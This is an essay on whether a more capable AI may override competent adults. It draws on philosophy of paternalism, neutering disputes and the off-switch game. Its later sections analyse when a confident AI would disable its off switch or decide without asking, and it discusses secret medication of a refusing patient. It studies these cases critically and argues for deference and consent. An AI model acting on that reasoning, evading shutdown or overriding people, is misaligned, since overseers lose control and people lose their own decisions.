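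This reply requires an explanation of why the threshold is where it is. Den Hartogh (2015) argues in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that nobody has given one without appealing to considerations besides people's control over their own lives. If that control were all that mattered, people would only need to be able to tell their options apart and choose one. Many people with dementia can do that, yet most of us would not let all of them manage their savings. We ask for more because we want to protect people from harm, or because we doubt that a confused choice expresses what they have long cared about.

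A defender of the AI could argue that if the threshold balances the harm people do to themselves against the harm of interfering, it should rise when the guardian makes fewer mistakes. Den Hartogh considers a simple version of this idea, on which a person may decide for herself only where others have more reason to trust her judgment than their own. He rejects it because interference also damages trust, self-respect and a person's standing as an equal. A more capable guardian would still do that damage, so the threshold need not keep rising as AI improves. It might rise somewhat, though, and den Hartogh would rather admit this than hide it by calling the person "incompetent". He would openly weigh how well the person can decide, how much harm she risks, how central the choice is to her values, and how invasive the interference would be. On this approach, a law that makes moped riders wear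 helmets is much easier to defend than forced medication.

Others keep the threshold but let it vary. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* proposes that the riskier a decision is, the more ability a person must show before she gains a full right against interference. An AI might foresee dangers that no doctor would notice, so under this rule it could require people to show more ability simply because it saw more risk.

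Drawing on the bioethicist Mark Wicclair, Den Hartogh argues that someone who is not competent to refuse an operation is not competent to accept it either, because she lacks the ability to choose between the two. In practice, doctors rarely question a patient's competence until she disagrees with them. Den Hartogh thinks that is reasonable, since nobody could test every patient, but a finding of incompetence must then invalidate her consent as well as her refusal. An AI that treated people's agreement as valid and their refusals as signs of incompetence would not be measuring competence.

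### Who makes life difficult

Wikler noticed a complication in his own solution. Whether someone can manage her money depends on what managing money involves. A woman who copes well with cash in labelled envelopes may be unable to compare mortgages. If lenders had to write simpler contracts, more people with intellectual disabilities would count as competent, although their abilities would be the same. People of average intelligence have built a world that suits them, and simplifying it could take away complicated arrangements that benefit everyone else. Where the threshold for competence falls is therefore partly a question of fairness.

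If gifted people ran everything, they could do the same for themselves. In a 2009 essay on technology that enhances the mind, Wikler argued that an enhanced majority might be justified in limiting everyone else's liberties for their own good, just as people of average intelligence now limit the liberties of those they consider incompetent. He returned to the two conceptions of competence in *Cognitive Disability, Paternalism, and the Global Burden of Disease* (2010). One reply is that liberal principles let competent people protect incompetent ones without letting brilliant people rule competent ones. That reply works only while ordinary people can still cope with ordinary life. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a division between enhanced and unenhanced people arising in a decent liberal democracy, without a coup.

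An AI-run economy could raise the threshold for managing one's own affairs above the ability of most adults, without anyone intending it. Suppose AI systems negotiate pensions with one another and get better terms from contracts with thousands of clauses that change every hour. A retired teacher who used to look after her own savings can no longer follow what she owns. The AI that takes over her account can truthfully say that she is unable to manage it, but she is unable because AI systems made the contracts too complex for her to follow.

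People could also fall below a fixed threshold. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people escape the fatigue of making decisions by letting a far more intelligent AI choose their dinner, their job, their partner and how they vote. Nobody forces them, and the paper points to signs that people already give up liberty readily for convenience. After twenty years of this, some might really be unable to choose a job.

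Two limits would help. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues against treating competence as all-or-nothing and favours limited guardianship, in which a guardian decides only the matters a person cannot handle. On that model, an AI that ran the teacher's pension would have no say in whom she married. The second limit is that an AI should try to simplify a decision before taking it over. An AI that can write a contract with thousands of clauses can also offer her a one-page version or explain the long one. Wikler's problem was hard because simplifying things for some people burdens others. A very capable AI would make simplification easy, so it would have less excuse for taking over.

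Whoever holds power also tends to decide who is above the threshold. John Stuart Mill thought people should run their own lives once they could improve through discussion. That is a sensible test, but he used it to exclude children and entire societies he considered backward, even though millions of people in those societies could discuss their own affairs. He thought despotism over such societies was legitimate if it aimed at their improvement. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years, while it ruled much of India.

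### Mill's bridge

Mill also gave the standard example of permissible interference. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he speaks only Japanese and a bystander cannot warn him, so the bystander may hold him back by force. A soft paternalist would hold him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, perhaps to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist may sometimes keep holding him even then.

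The philosopher Joel Feinberg doubted that soft paternalism was really paternalism. A man about to fall into a river presumably does not want to, so stopping him serves what he wants. Feinberg would let the state prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when the state needs to step in briefly to find out whether it is (quoted in Arneson 1980, *Mill versus Paternalism*).

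Den Hartogh replies that the bridge example makes soft paternalism look more innocent than it usually is. The man has no attachment to his belief that the bridge is safe and will be grateful for the warning. A woman with dementia whose family no longer lets her cook will not be grateful. Explaining the reason to her may not help, though her family may be able to justify the rule to everyone else.

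Soft paternalism could also justify far more interference by an AI. The man at the bridge lacks one important fact, but everyone always lacks important facts that a very capable AI knows. If that makes their choices uninformed, the AI may interfere with nearly any of them. Feinberg's position avoids this only if an informed choice requires knowing what is likely to happen, but not everything the AI knows about why. People already make most decisions this way. Passengers can choose to fly without understanding lift, provided they know roughly how safe flying is. An AI that cannot explain a drug's chemistry to a patient can still tell her that, of a hundred people like her, ninety would be alive in five years with the drug and forty without it. Once she understands that, a soft paternalist has no further reason to interfere with her choice.

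### What is left of Mill's case against interference

Some of Mill's reasons for leaving competent adults alone would not apply to an AI that really knew better. He thought people usually know their own feelings and circumstances better than others do, and care more about their own wellbeing. He also thought that when the public interferes in private life, it will probably interfere in the wrong place, because majorities mistake their own tastes for other people's good. These reasons would not count against an AI that understood a woman better than she understood herself and cared about her as much as she cared about herself. Gerald Dworkin observed in an early essay on Mill that such utilitarian arguments can establish only a presumption against interfering. Showing that interference usually does harm does not show that it is wrong where it reliably does good.

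Mill's argument from practice still partly holds. He compared judgment to a muscle, which people strengthen only by using it. An AI could try to preserve that benefit by allowing small mistakes and preventing disastrous ones, as a parent lets a child fall off a low wall but not a high one. But someone who knows that the AI will prevent every serious mistake never practises making a serious decision. This is a stronger reason not to interfere with a twenty-year-old than with a dying man, who has less time to use what he learns.

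He also valued unusual lives as experiments from which everyone could learn. An AI that could predict how such lives would turn out would make some of the experiments unnecessary, but it would have learned to do so from the records of people who had been free to live that way.

Mill's last reason does not depend on results. He wrote that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not best in itself. Better forecasts cannot weaken that claim, since Mill already grants that someone else might arrange the person's life better. He made an exception for people who would sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. An AI could say that a patient who refuses a life-saving drug also ends her freedom. But forced treatment would put someone else in charge of her life, which her death would not do.

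Not everyone agrees that this last reason should outweigh every benefit. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* argues that the principled objections to hard paternalism fail even for someone who believes in a right to self-determination. Den Hartogh similarly asks why a person's interest in shaping their life should always outweigh their interest in having a life at all.

### Conly's case for coercion

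The philosopher Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2012). Psychologists have found that people predictably misjudge risks, give too much weight to the present, and stick with whatever option they already have. Some reformers respond with nudges that leave every option open, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Conly thinks nudges don't go far enough. If many smokers will regret smoking and a warning does not stop them, she would ban cigarettes. She would also limit portion sizes and make people save for retirement.

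She accepts a coercive measure only if it meets four conditions:

1. It prevents something that conflicts with people's own long-term goals.
2. It works.
3. Its benefits outweigh its costs, including the distress of being coerced.
4. It is the most efficient way to prevent the harm.

The first condition keeps Conly from imposing her own ideas of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction between means and ends with two people about to jump out of a window. One believes he will float to the ground, and the other thinks it is important to be spontaneous. Someone who corrects only people's means, as Conly does, may restrain the first jumper but not the second. A well-informed smoker who prefers cigarettes to a longer life is therefore a difficult case for her. A general ban would stop him too, so she has to defend it by the good it does the many smokers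 who want to live longer. Pope, in *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, also justifies paternalism by its benefits, and proposes seven conditions of his own.

A capable AI could meet Conly's conditions more often than a government can. It could distinguish smokers who are content from those who will regret smoking, and stop only the latter. It would also know which measures work. But it could not use one of Conly's best replies to the charge that such interference is disrespectful. She says that everyone, including legislators, has the same mental weaknesses, so a ban on cigarettes does not mark anyone as inferior. The legislators who pass the ban cannot smoke either. An AI that claimed to be free of these weaknesses would be implying that people are inferior to it, and it would not be subject to the rules it imposed.

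### What Shiffrin and Quong object to

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong think the wrong lies in the judgment behind the interference. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Shiffrin describes a paternalist as someone who takes over a decision that properly belongs to another person because she considers her own judgment or ability better. She need not be acting for the other person's good. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Quong says a paternalist tries to improve someone's life because he doubts that she would choose well even with the relevant information. He thinks this is presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as if she could not form and pursue her own idea of a good life. Stopping the man at the bridge does not treat him this way, since anyone might fail to notice that a bridge is damaged.

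The argument for AI rule relies on the judgment that an AI reasons better than the adults it would rule, which critics find insulting. A defender of AI rule will answer that the judgment is true. A child who cannot swim has no grounds to feel insulted when a lifeguard says so, and the defender will say the same of an adult who reasons less well than an AI.

Shiffrin can grant that the AI's opinion of its own ability is accurate, because she objects to its acting on that opinion in someone else's affairs. A grandmaster may be right that he would play my position better than I would. If he reaches over and moves my queen, he has taken over my game, even though I may win. Quong answers by appealing to the threshold. Free and equal citizens need sufficient capacity to run their lives, and people who have it do not lose their status when someone more capable arrives. If an AI overrode a woman's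 decision, it would deny her the status that this capacity is supposed to give her, even if it said that it regarded her as perfectly able to decide and merely less able than itself.

Neither philosopher shows that disrespect is worse than every harm it might prevent. Quong calls paternalism only presumptively wrong, so a trivial interference that saved a life could still be permissible. But their argument explains why a fully competent adult can have a serious complaint against a guardian who has made her better off.

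### Raz and the limits of good advice

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that superior judgment can create authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he restates his "service conception", which holds that authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have. His main condition is that a person would act better on those reasons by following the authority's instructions than by relying on her own judgment.

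A woman who faces 100 yes-or-no decisions about her savings might get 60 right on her own, while an AI would get 90 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree 42 times, and the AI will be right in 36 of those cases. If she follows the AI only when she already agrees with it, she will still get 60 right, so to get 90 she has to follow it even when she thinks it is mistaken. That is why Raz holds that an authority's instructions should replace a person's own judgment on the matter instead of being one more consideration to weigh.

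Raz adds a second condition, that getting the right answer must be more important than deciding for oneself. This protects many personal decisions. Most people would let an expert choose the dose of their antibiotic, but not whom they marry, even if the expert were likely to choose better. On Raz's account, authority also varies from person to person. A government agency may have authority over a layman about the safety of a medicine but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than the agency does.

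*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) uses Raz's conditions to examine law-making with generative AI. It distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from epistemic authority, which gives them reasons to believe. An AI doctor could easily have epistemic authority without practical authority. Its patients would be foolish to doubt its predictions, but they would still have to decide what to do about them.

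People must also be able to know that an authority meets Raz's conditions, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, argues that this requirement causes problems for his theory. How hard it would be to know this about an AI would depend on the subject. Patients could check its survival predictions against what happened to earlier patients, but they have no comparable record for checking its judgment that a longer life with more pain is better than a shorter one with less.

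Some critics think Raz's main condition is the wrong test for authority. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that my doing better by following someone's instructions is the wrong kind of reason for him to have authority over me. If I would save more money by obeying my strict neighbour, I have a good reason to listen to him, but it doesn't follow that he may give me orders or that I owe him an explanation if I buy a boat. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's condition also fails to explain what makes a democratic government legitimate.

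### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone should rule because he knows what should be done. He points out that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from expertise.

Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another source of political authority. He requires a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones. Even if one religion were true and its leaders knew God's will, that would not entitle them to coerce atheists on religious grounds. Not every objection counts, because Estlund excludes some views, such as the belief that one's race should rule others. He applies the same test to giving educated people more votes. Reasonable people may suspect that the educated have biases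 that cancel out their extra knowledge, and even if that suspicion is false, it defeats the claim that the educated should rule.

The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a far better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund does not think majorities get their authority from numbers alone. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdicts bind people even when they are wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. But he admits in his 2019 paper that if another system would produce much more just laws, it is hard to see why people should always give those laws up to rule one another as equals.

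A long record of success would make an AI's authority harder to reject under Estlund's test. Today a reasonable person can suspect that a system favours the company that trained it. Decades of accurate diagnoses might make it unreasonable to doubt the system's diagnoses, but it would still be reasonable to doubt its views about religion, family or when to stop treatment, because its record would not cover those subjects.

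His 2019 paper also suggests that an AI might have a better claim to govern than to run anyone's private life. Voters rule over other people, so incompetent voters harm others as well as themselves. Estlund therefore thinks each person's claim to a share of political power is much weaker than her claim to make choices that mainly affect herself. Someone could consistently think that an AI should set interest rates but should not choose her medicines.

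Several philosophers and lawyers have applied these ideas to existing AI. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, holds that power must be exercised by the right people as well as exercised well. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) similarly argues that showing a decision to be correct does not show that the right body made it by a proper procedure. The paper accepts that patients need not check everything a good doctor does, because they can often verify results, have grounds for trust and share the doctor's aims. It finds that these conditions are often missing when organizations exercise power through computers. A kind and accurate AI would meet some of these conditions, but someone would still have to put it in charge. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) asks what democratic authority AI companies have to build such powerful systems. *Regulating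 for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that even correct decisions look arbitrary if the system cannot give reasons that people understand.

AI researchers have begun to ask the same question about individual users. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes designing AI to support human flourishing, asks, without answering, when a system might resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term good, and who has the standing to say what that good is.

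### Whether the AI may treat the woman who refuses

The seriously ill woman understands what her doctors have told her, and the AI correctly predicts that treatment would add years to her life.

| View | May the AI treat her anyway? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative competence | Yes | An even abler AI that disagreed |
| Threshold competence | No | Evidence that she cannot understand or weigh the choice |
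| Soft paternalism (Feinberg) | No, though it may check that she is informed | Ignorance, pressure or confusion |
| Den Hartogh's weighing | Probably not | A milder intervention, or a refusal at odds with her lasting values |
| Conly | Only if treatment serves her own long-term goals at an acceptable cost | What she cares about most |
| Shiffrin and Quong | No, unless something outweighs a strong presumption | A very small intrusion and a very large benefit |
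| Raz | Probably not, though she should believe its predictions | A decision where accuracy matters more than making it herself |
| Estlund | No | Her consent |

Raz gives even less support to secret treatment than the table suggests. His theory is about people who do better by following instructions. An AI that slipped the drug into another prescription would give her no instruction to follow, so it could not claim to be guiding her.

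Conly's view comes closest to allowing the treatment without assuming that the abler party always decides. Suppose the woman wants above all to see her grandson grow up, but refuses the drug because she remembers how badly a relative coped with an older version. This looks like the kind of error Conly has in mind, where a vivid memory outweighs better evidence. The AI would still have to show that forcing her was the most efficient way to correct the error. Introducing her to three patients who had taken the new version might work as well, with far fewer drawbacks. If she met them and still refused, the AI would have to consider that it had misjudged how much she wanted the extra years.

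The threshold view is hardest to defend when the benefit of treatment far outweighs the burden. If one painless pill would give her forty healthy years and she refused it because she disliked the colour, few people would simply let her die. Den Hartogh discusses a healthy, happy man who wants to die at 42 because Elvis Presley did. Den Hartogh thinks we cannot accept this as the man's real reason, because reasons have to make some sense as part of a human life. A defender of the threshold can say the same about the pill and question whether she understands the choice. But if only the size of the benefit prompts that question, den Hartogh is right that the threshold was never purely about ability. The woman's actual reasons raise no such doubt. She dreads months of nausea because she has watched someone she loved go through it, and a doctor who disagrees with her can still see why she refuses.

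## When caretakers doubt or disagree

Defenders of AI rule can stipulate that the AI is right about people, but real caretakers can't be sure they are right. Even vets disagree about when to neuter a healthy dog. More evidence can settle their disagreements about facts, but not those about values or about who should decide.

### American practice and Norwegian law

*The Views of the UK Public Towards Routine Neutering of Dogs and Cats* (Wongsaengchan and McKeegan, 2019) reports that professional bodies for American vets strongly encourage routine neutering, and that about 64% of American dogs are neutered. Science Norway's *Should dogs be neutered?* says that over 90% of American males are neutered, but cites no source. If both figures were right, fewer than 40% of American females would be neutered, which is hard to believe.

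Norway's Animal Welfare Act, by contrast, forbids surgery unless the animal's health provides "a justifiable reason" for it, in the Norwegian government's English version. It permits castration when this is "necessary for animal welfare reasons, or other specific reasons". Farstad explains in *Canine neutering* that under an earlier law, from 1974, a vet could neuter a dog to treat a disease of its reproductive organs but not to prevent one. The current Act, from 2009, is a little looser. Vets may now consider serious behaviour problems, and guide dogs are exempt, but the vet must still justify each operation individually.

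Norwegians disagreed about neutering dogs when Science Norway interviewed them around 2012. Torunn Knævelsrud, an official at the Norwegian Food Safety Authority, thought a healthy female's risk of womb infection or mammary tumours was too small to justify spaying her. She also said neutering could never replace training. Therese Bienek, a vet who had worked in both Norway and America, said she had stitched more bite wounds in Oslo than anywhere else, and had treated only one dog bitten by another in two years in America. Her experience is weak evidence that neutering reduces biting, because Americans may also keep their dogs apart more. Bienek sometimes had to refuse operations she thought were best for the animal, and she wanted owners and vets to decide.

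The two countries may share more values than their laws suggest. Knævelsrud said that Norway had no stray dogs and allowed owners to neuter cats because cats roam and have homeless kittens. The British vet Nick Marsh observes that most cats are neutered even in countries where people regard neutering a dog as mutilation. Someone who approves of the operation only when it prevents unwanted litters could therefore oppose it for a Norwegian dog and support it for an American one.

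That does not explain why Americans neuter dogs that never meet a mate. For these dogs, the disagreement is about how likely a disease must be before a vet may remove a healthy organ to prevent it. Marsh points out that surgeons do not routinely remove people's appendixes, although appendicitis can kill.

Sweden has allowed neutering without a medical reason since 1988, though writers often group it with Norway, and Wongsaengchan and McKeegan list it among the countries that require one. The Government Offices of Sweden's *Animal Welfare Act* (2018) bans surgery without a veterinary reason, but the accompanying *Animal Welfare Ordinance* (2019) permits castration "even when it is not necessary for veterinary medical reasons". Few Swedish dogs were neutered in the late 1990s, nearly a decade after the ban ended, so owners apparently had their own reasons for being reluctant.

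In *Spay/neuter laws as a debated approach*, Fossati (2022) finds no consensus that routine neutering benefits both animals and people, and reports that vets increasingly want to decide case by case.

### Street cats in Los Angeles

Cat advocates and conservationists have fought for years over trap-neuter-return. *How the “No Kill” Movement Betrays Its Name* (Franzen, 2023) describes the dispute in Los Angeles. Franzen, a birdwatcher, has long been associated with the American Bird Conservancy, which took part in the lawsuit he describes, so he is giving one side's account.

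The city had been developing a policy of promoting trap-neuter-return instead of accepting feral cats at its shelters, where staff had usually killed them. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the policy would leave more cats on the streets to hunt wildlife. In 2010 a judge ordered the city to stop because it had not done the environmental review that state law required, so the judge did not have to decide whether the policy would work.

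The city's draft review, which finally appeared in 2019, predicted that 20,000 extra operations a year would reduce the number of cats by 13% over thirty years. Estimates of the cat population range from 350,000 to 3 million, so 20,000 operations could reach between less than 1% and about 6% of them each year. In 2023 the city was on course to pay for only about 10,000 operations.

The two sides already agree on some of the facts, though better counts would help. Staycee Dains, who ran the city's animal services at the time, told Franzen there was a lot of evidence that trap-neuter-return does not reduce the overall number of cats, but she still thought it was better than nothing. Gail Raff, a volunteer who spends her evenings trapping cats, said that cats don't deserve to be outside and that she returns them only because there is no other option. She and her allies reject the alternative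 of killing them.

Travis Longcore, an ecologist whose group led the lawsuit, said he didn't mind volunteers sterilizing cats. He objected to a policy that left residents no way to have cats removed, even from a preschool playground. The programme the city council approved in 2020 kept the right to remove nuisance cats. This settled part of the dispute over who decides what happens to the cats, though the two sides still disagreed about how much a cat's life is worth.

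### India's street dogs

On 11 August 2025, two judges of India's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to round up every stray dog in and around Delhi and keep them in shelters. JURIST's *India Supreme Court permits release of stray dogs after vaccination, sterilization* reports that the order cited more than 25,000 dog bites in Delhi in 2024. Animal groups protested that the plan was cruel and would not work. Eleven days later, three judges called the order "too harsh" and said that India lacked the infrastructure to carry it out. They let the dogs return to their neighbourhoods after sterilization and vaccination, unless they were rabid or aggressive.

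In November the court made an exception, telling local authorities to remove dogs from schools, hospitals, sports grounds, and bus and railway stations, sterilize them, and never return them there. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Balancing Public Safety and Animal Welfare* (2026), animal welfare groups objected that this broke the national rules on street dogs. The court rejected their challenges in May 2026. SCC Online's *Applicability of ABC Rules, Tortious Liability, Euthanasia* reports that it exempted such places from the rule that sterilized dogs go back where they came from. The court held that protecting human life and safety takes priority over ordinary animal-welfare regulations.

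The May judgment also required every district to open at least one sterilization centre and allowed the authorities to kill incurably ill, rabid or demonstrably dangerous dogs where attacks were frequent. Supreme Court Observer's *Must citizens outsprint stray dogs to exercise Article 21?* reports the judges' finding that sterilization had been sporadic and underfunded since 2001. Supporters of sterilization can use this finding to argue that India has never properly tried it, while opponents can argue that after 25 years there is no reason to expect that it will.

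The problem has continued since the judgment. In October 2026 the Delhi High Court said the public was suffering because the authorities were apparently not following the Supreme Court's directions (Thapliyal, *Public Suffering Due To Authorities' Failure To Implement SC Directions*, 2026). The following month another High Court told two states and the city of Chandigarh to publish sterilization figures every month (Hindustan Times, *HC orders monthly sterilisation reports from Punjab, Haryana, Chandigarh*, 2026). The figures will show whether vets are operating, but not whether dogs are biting fewer people. The animal advocacy group In Defense of Animals welcomes the courts' oversight of sterilization but objects to the ban on returning some dogs (*A Turning Point for India’s Street Dogs?*).

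### What the British public thinks

Wongsaengchan and McKeegan surveyed 451 British adults in 2017, recruiting them through Facebook and on the streets of Glasgow. Between 86% and 90% supported routine neutering, depending on the species and sex of the animal, and around 10% thought vets should do it only for medical reasons. Women supported it more than men did, and cat owners more than other people did. The sample was not representative, but the majority is large enough that most British people probably approve of routine neutering.

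Support was as high for castrating male dogs (88%) as for spaying females (86%). British vets already treated the two differently, and had recommended since 2006 that owners consider castration case by case. Respondents ranked preventing reproductive disease among their main reasons for neutering dogs of either sex, although the medical case is much weaker for males. Some of them might therefore change their minds if they knew more. Health statistics would not change the minds of others, such as the respondent who wrote that people have no right to cut off any part of an animal, because that objection isn't about health.

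The table sorts each dispute by what people disagree about.

| Dispute | Facts | Values | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutering Norwegian dogs | How often intact dogs fall ill or fight | Whether prevention justifies removing a healthy organ | Owners and vets, or the regulator |
| Street cats in Los Angeles | How many cats there are, and whether sterilization reduces them | How to weigh cats against the animals they kill | City officials, or residents who want cats removed |
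| Street dogs in India | Whether removing dogs prevents bites | How much risk people should accept so that dogs can live freely | The courts, or local authorities under the national rules |
| Castrating British dogs | Whether castration improves a male's health | Whether an intact body matters apart from health | Owners, or vets |

A caretaker that is unsure of the facts can look for evidence or try something reversible first. If the conflict is about values, the caretaker can sometimes find a step both sides accept, such as waiting until a large dog has finished growing before castrating him. But if people dispute who should decide, a caretaker that acts before they agree has settled that question in its own favour.

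### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out how much a caretaker gains by letting someone stop it. Their model has a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't certain what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The robot has three options:

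1. It can act without asking, which is worth U.
2. It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose first that she knows what U is and always chooses correctly. She lets the robot act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so she gets whichever is larger, U or 0. Averaged over everything the robot thinks possible, asking is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average. A robot that doesn't ask has to choose between acting every time, which is worth E[U] on average, and never acting, which is worth 0. The best it can do is max(E[U], 0). The gain from asking is therefore

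Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from asking is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be smaller than either E[U] or 0. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm, so even a robot that is 99% sure of itself does better by asking. The robot has this reason to ask as long as it wants to help her and has some doubt about how, even if it has no respect for her right to decide.

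For example, an intervention might have an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Acting without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Asking someone who is always right is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she blocks the intervention whenever it would do harm. Real people make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, she lets a good intervention through with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e, so asking her is worth

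0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e.

| What the caretaker does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Acts without asking | 2 |
| Asks someone who is always right | 8 |
| Asks someone who is wrong 10% of the time | 6.6 |
| Asks someone whose answer is no better than a coin toss | 1 |
| Runs a reversible trial that costs 1 and reveals the truth | 7 |

Asking is better than acting without asking as long as e, the chance that the person consulted is wrong, is below 6/14, or about 43%. Even someone who is wrong 40% of the time is worth consulting, because the harm she might prevent is three times as large as the benefit she might block. If the possible harm were only 10 units, acting without asking would have an expected value of 6 units, and asking her would be better only if she were wrong less than 20% of the time.

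Most dogs would fail even the generous test on sterilization. A dog doesn't know what the operation does, so its answer is no better than a coin toss, and relying on it is worth 1, which is less than acting is worth. A dog that struggles at every visit to the vet is even less help. Its answer is always no, so an owner who obeyed it would never act and would get 0.

### When a robot has no reason to ask

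Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example, in which a driverless car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child could not understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond to one. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the concern is the child's limited ability to reason.

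A person may make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In the example above, she might wrongly block the good intervention 27% of the time but wrongly allow the harmful one only 5% of the time, for an overall error rate of about 22%. Asking her is worth about 5.6, compared with 4.9 for someone who makes as many mistakes overall but is equally likely to be wrong about either intervention. A caretaker that counts her mistakes without considering how much was at stake in each will underrate her.

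When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

Δ = σ²R − |μ|C.

R measures how much more likely she is to let the robot go ahead as U increases, and C is the chance that she overrules its best guess. The first term is the value of what the robot learns from her answer, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. A nearly certain robot has almost nothing to learn from her, so only the second term remains.

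The more confident the AI is, the less reason it has to consult people, which is the model's most worrying feature for anyone who hopes the model will keep a very capable AI under control. If the AI is 99% sure that the intervention will do good, it estimates that acting is worth 9.6 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, where e is how often the people it asks are wrong. It will therefore consult only people who are wrong less than 3% of the time. If it is completely certain, it has no reason to consult anyone who might be wrong.

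If the AI is also overconfident, it will do worse than it expects. Suppose it is 99% sure in cases where it is right only 80% of the time. It will not ask someone who is wrong 10% of the time, and will average 2 when it could have averaged 6.6. Making an AI doubt itself more than the evidence warrants is not a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

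They also point out that in their model the robot can learn what the human wants only by asking her. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and then decide for itself. An AI that could read a patient's messages and medical records would have such sources.

Later work has changed how the game represents what each player knows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts it as a game in which chance sets the value of the action and only the human sees that value. It emphasizes that a designer has to strike a balance, since a robot that is too certain will ignore an irrational human, and one that is too uncertain will keep asking and be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls that setting artificial and proposes a game in which one player's behaviour can reveal what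 the other does not know. It also covers people with limited rationality and options they cannot compare.

The seriously ill woman who refuses treatment may be unable to compare her options because she has no fixed rate at which she would trade months of nausea for years of life. If so, there is no number U for the AI to estimate, however well it predicts how long she would be nauseated and how long she would live. Asking her can still settle whether to treat her, because her answer is partly a decision about what to value.

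If there is such a number, and the AI estimates it better than she does, then the AI has no reason within the off-switch game to let her stop it. She would have to rely on the moral objections to overriding a competent adult, which don't depend on who predicts better.

### Trying something reversible first

A reversible trial helps most when nobody's answer is reliable. In the example, the trial involves a loss of 1 and is worth 7, which beats asking anyone who is wrong more than about 7% of the time. Even with a loss of 6, the trial would be worth as much as acting without asking.

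Real trials are less informative. For example, a male dog's behaviour on the hormone implant is an unreliable guide to his behaviour after castration. If such a trial gave the wrong answer 20% of the time and still cost 1, it would be worth 4.2, about twice as much as going straight to surgery. The owner would be relying on how the dog fares during the trial, which is more informative than whether the dog struggles on the vet's table.

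The woman's doctors could similarly offer her two weeks on the drug and promise to stop whenever she asks. She would learn how bad the nausea is for her, which neither she nor the AI knows for certain. But she would have to agree to the trial, because treating her secretly would override her even if it lasted only two weeks.

Some trials can be stopped but not fully reversed. If an AI manages a man's money for a year as an experiment, he may be out of practice by the end and reasonably prefer to let it continue. If the trial has changed what he wants, his choice cannot show what he wanted before. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when an illness progresses while everyone waits for the result. A caretaker should therefore compare what each option, including doing nothing, would make impossible later.

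The Indian court could withdraw its August order after eleven days, and the authorities could still have released any dogs they had already caught. But the court later permitted the killing of dangerous dogs, and withdrawing that permission would not bring back a dog killed because someone wrongly classed it as dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

Mistakes in neutering are also more likely because several people may look after an animal during its life, and any one of them can have it neutered, but the others can't undo it. Farstad describes a Norwegian vet who neutered a whole litter of puppies at eight weeks old, before their new owners took them home. The authorities asked an advisory council whether this was legal, since the Act seems to require a vet to discuss each dog's welfare with its owner.

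The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose an act would be harmful, and five well-meaning caretakers each decide independently whether to do it. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it, the probability that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 67%. The act happens if the most optimistic of the five approves it, even if nobody is reckless.

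Requiring more than one approval is a remedy, but it also blocks some good acts. In the table, each caretaker is assumed to have an 80% chance of approving an act that would help.

| Who has to approve | Harmful act goes ahead | Helpful act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A single caretaker | 20% | 80% |
| Any one of five | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three of five | 6% | 94% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

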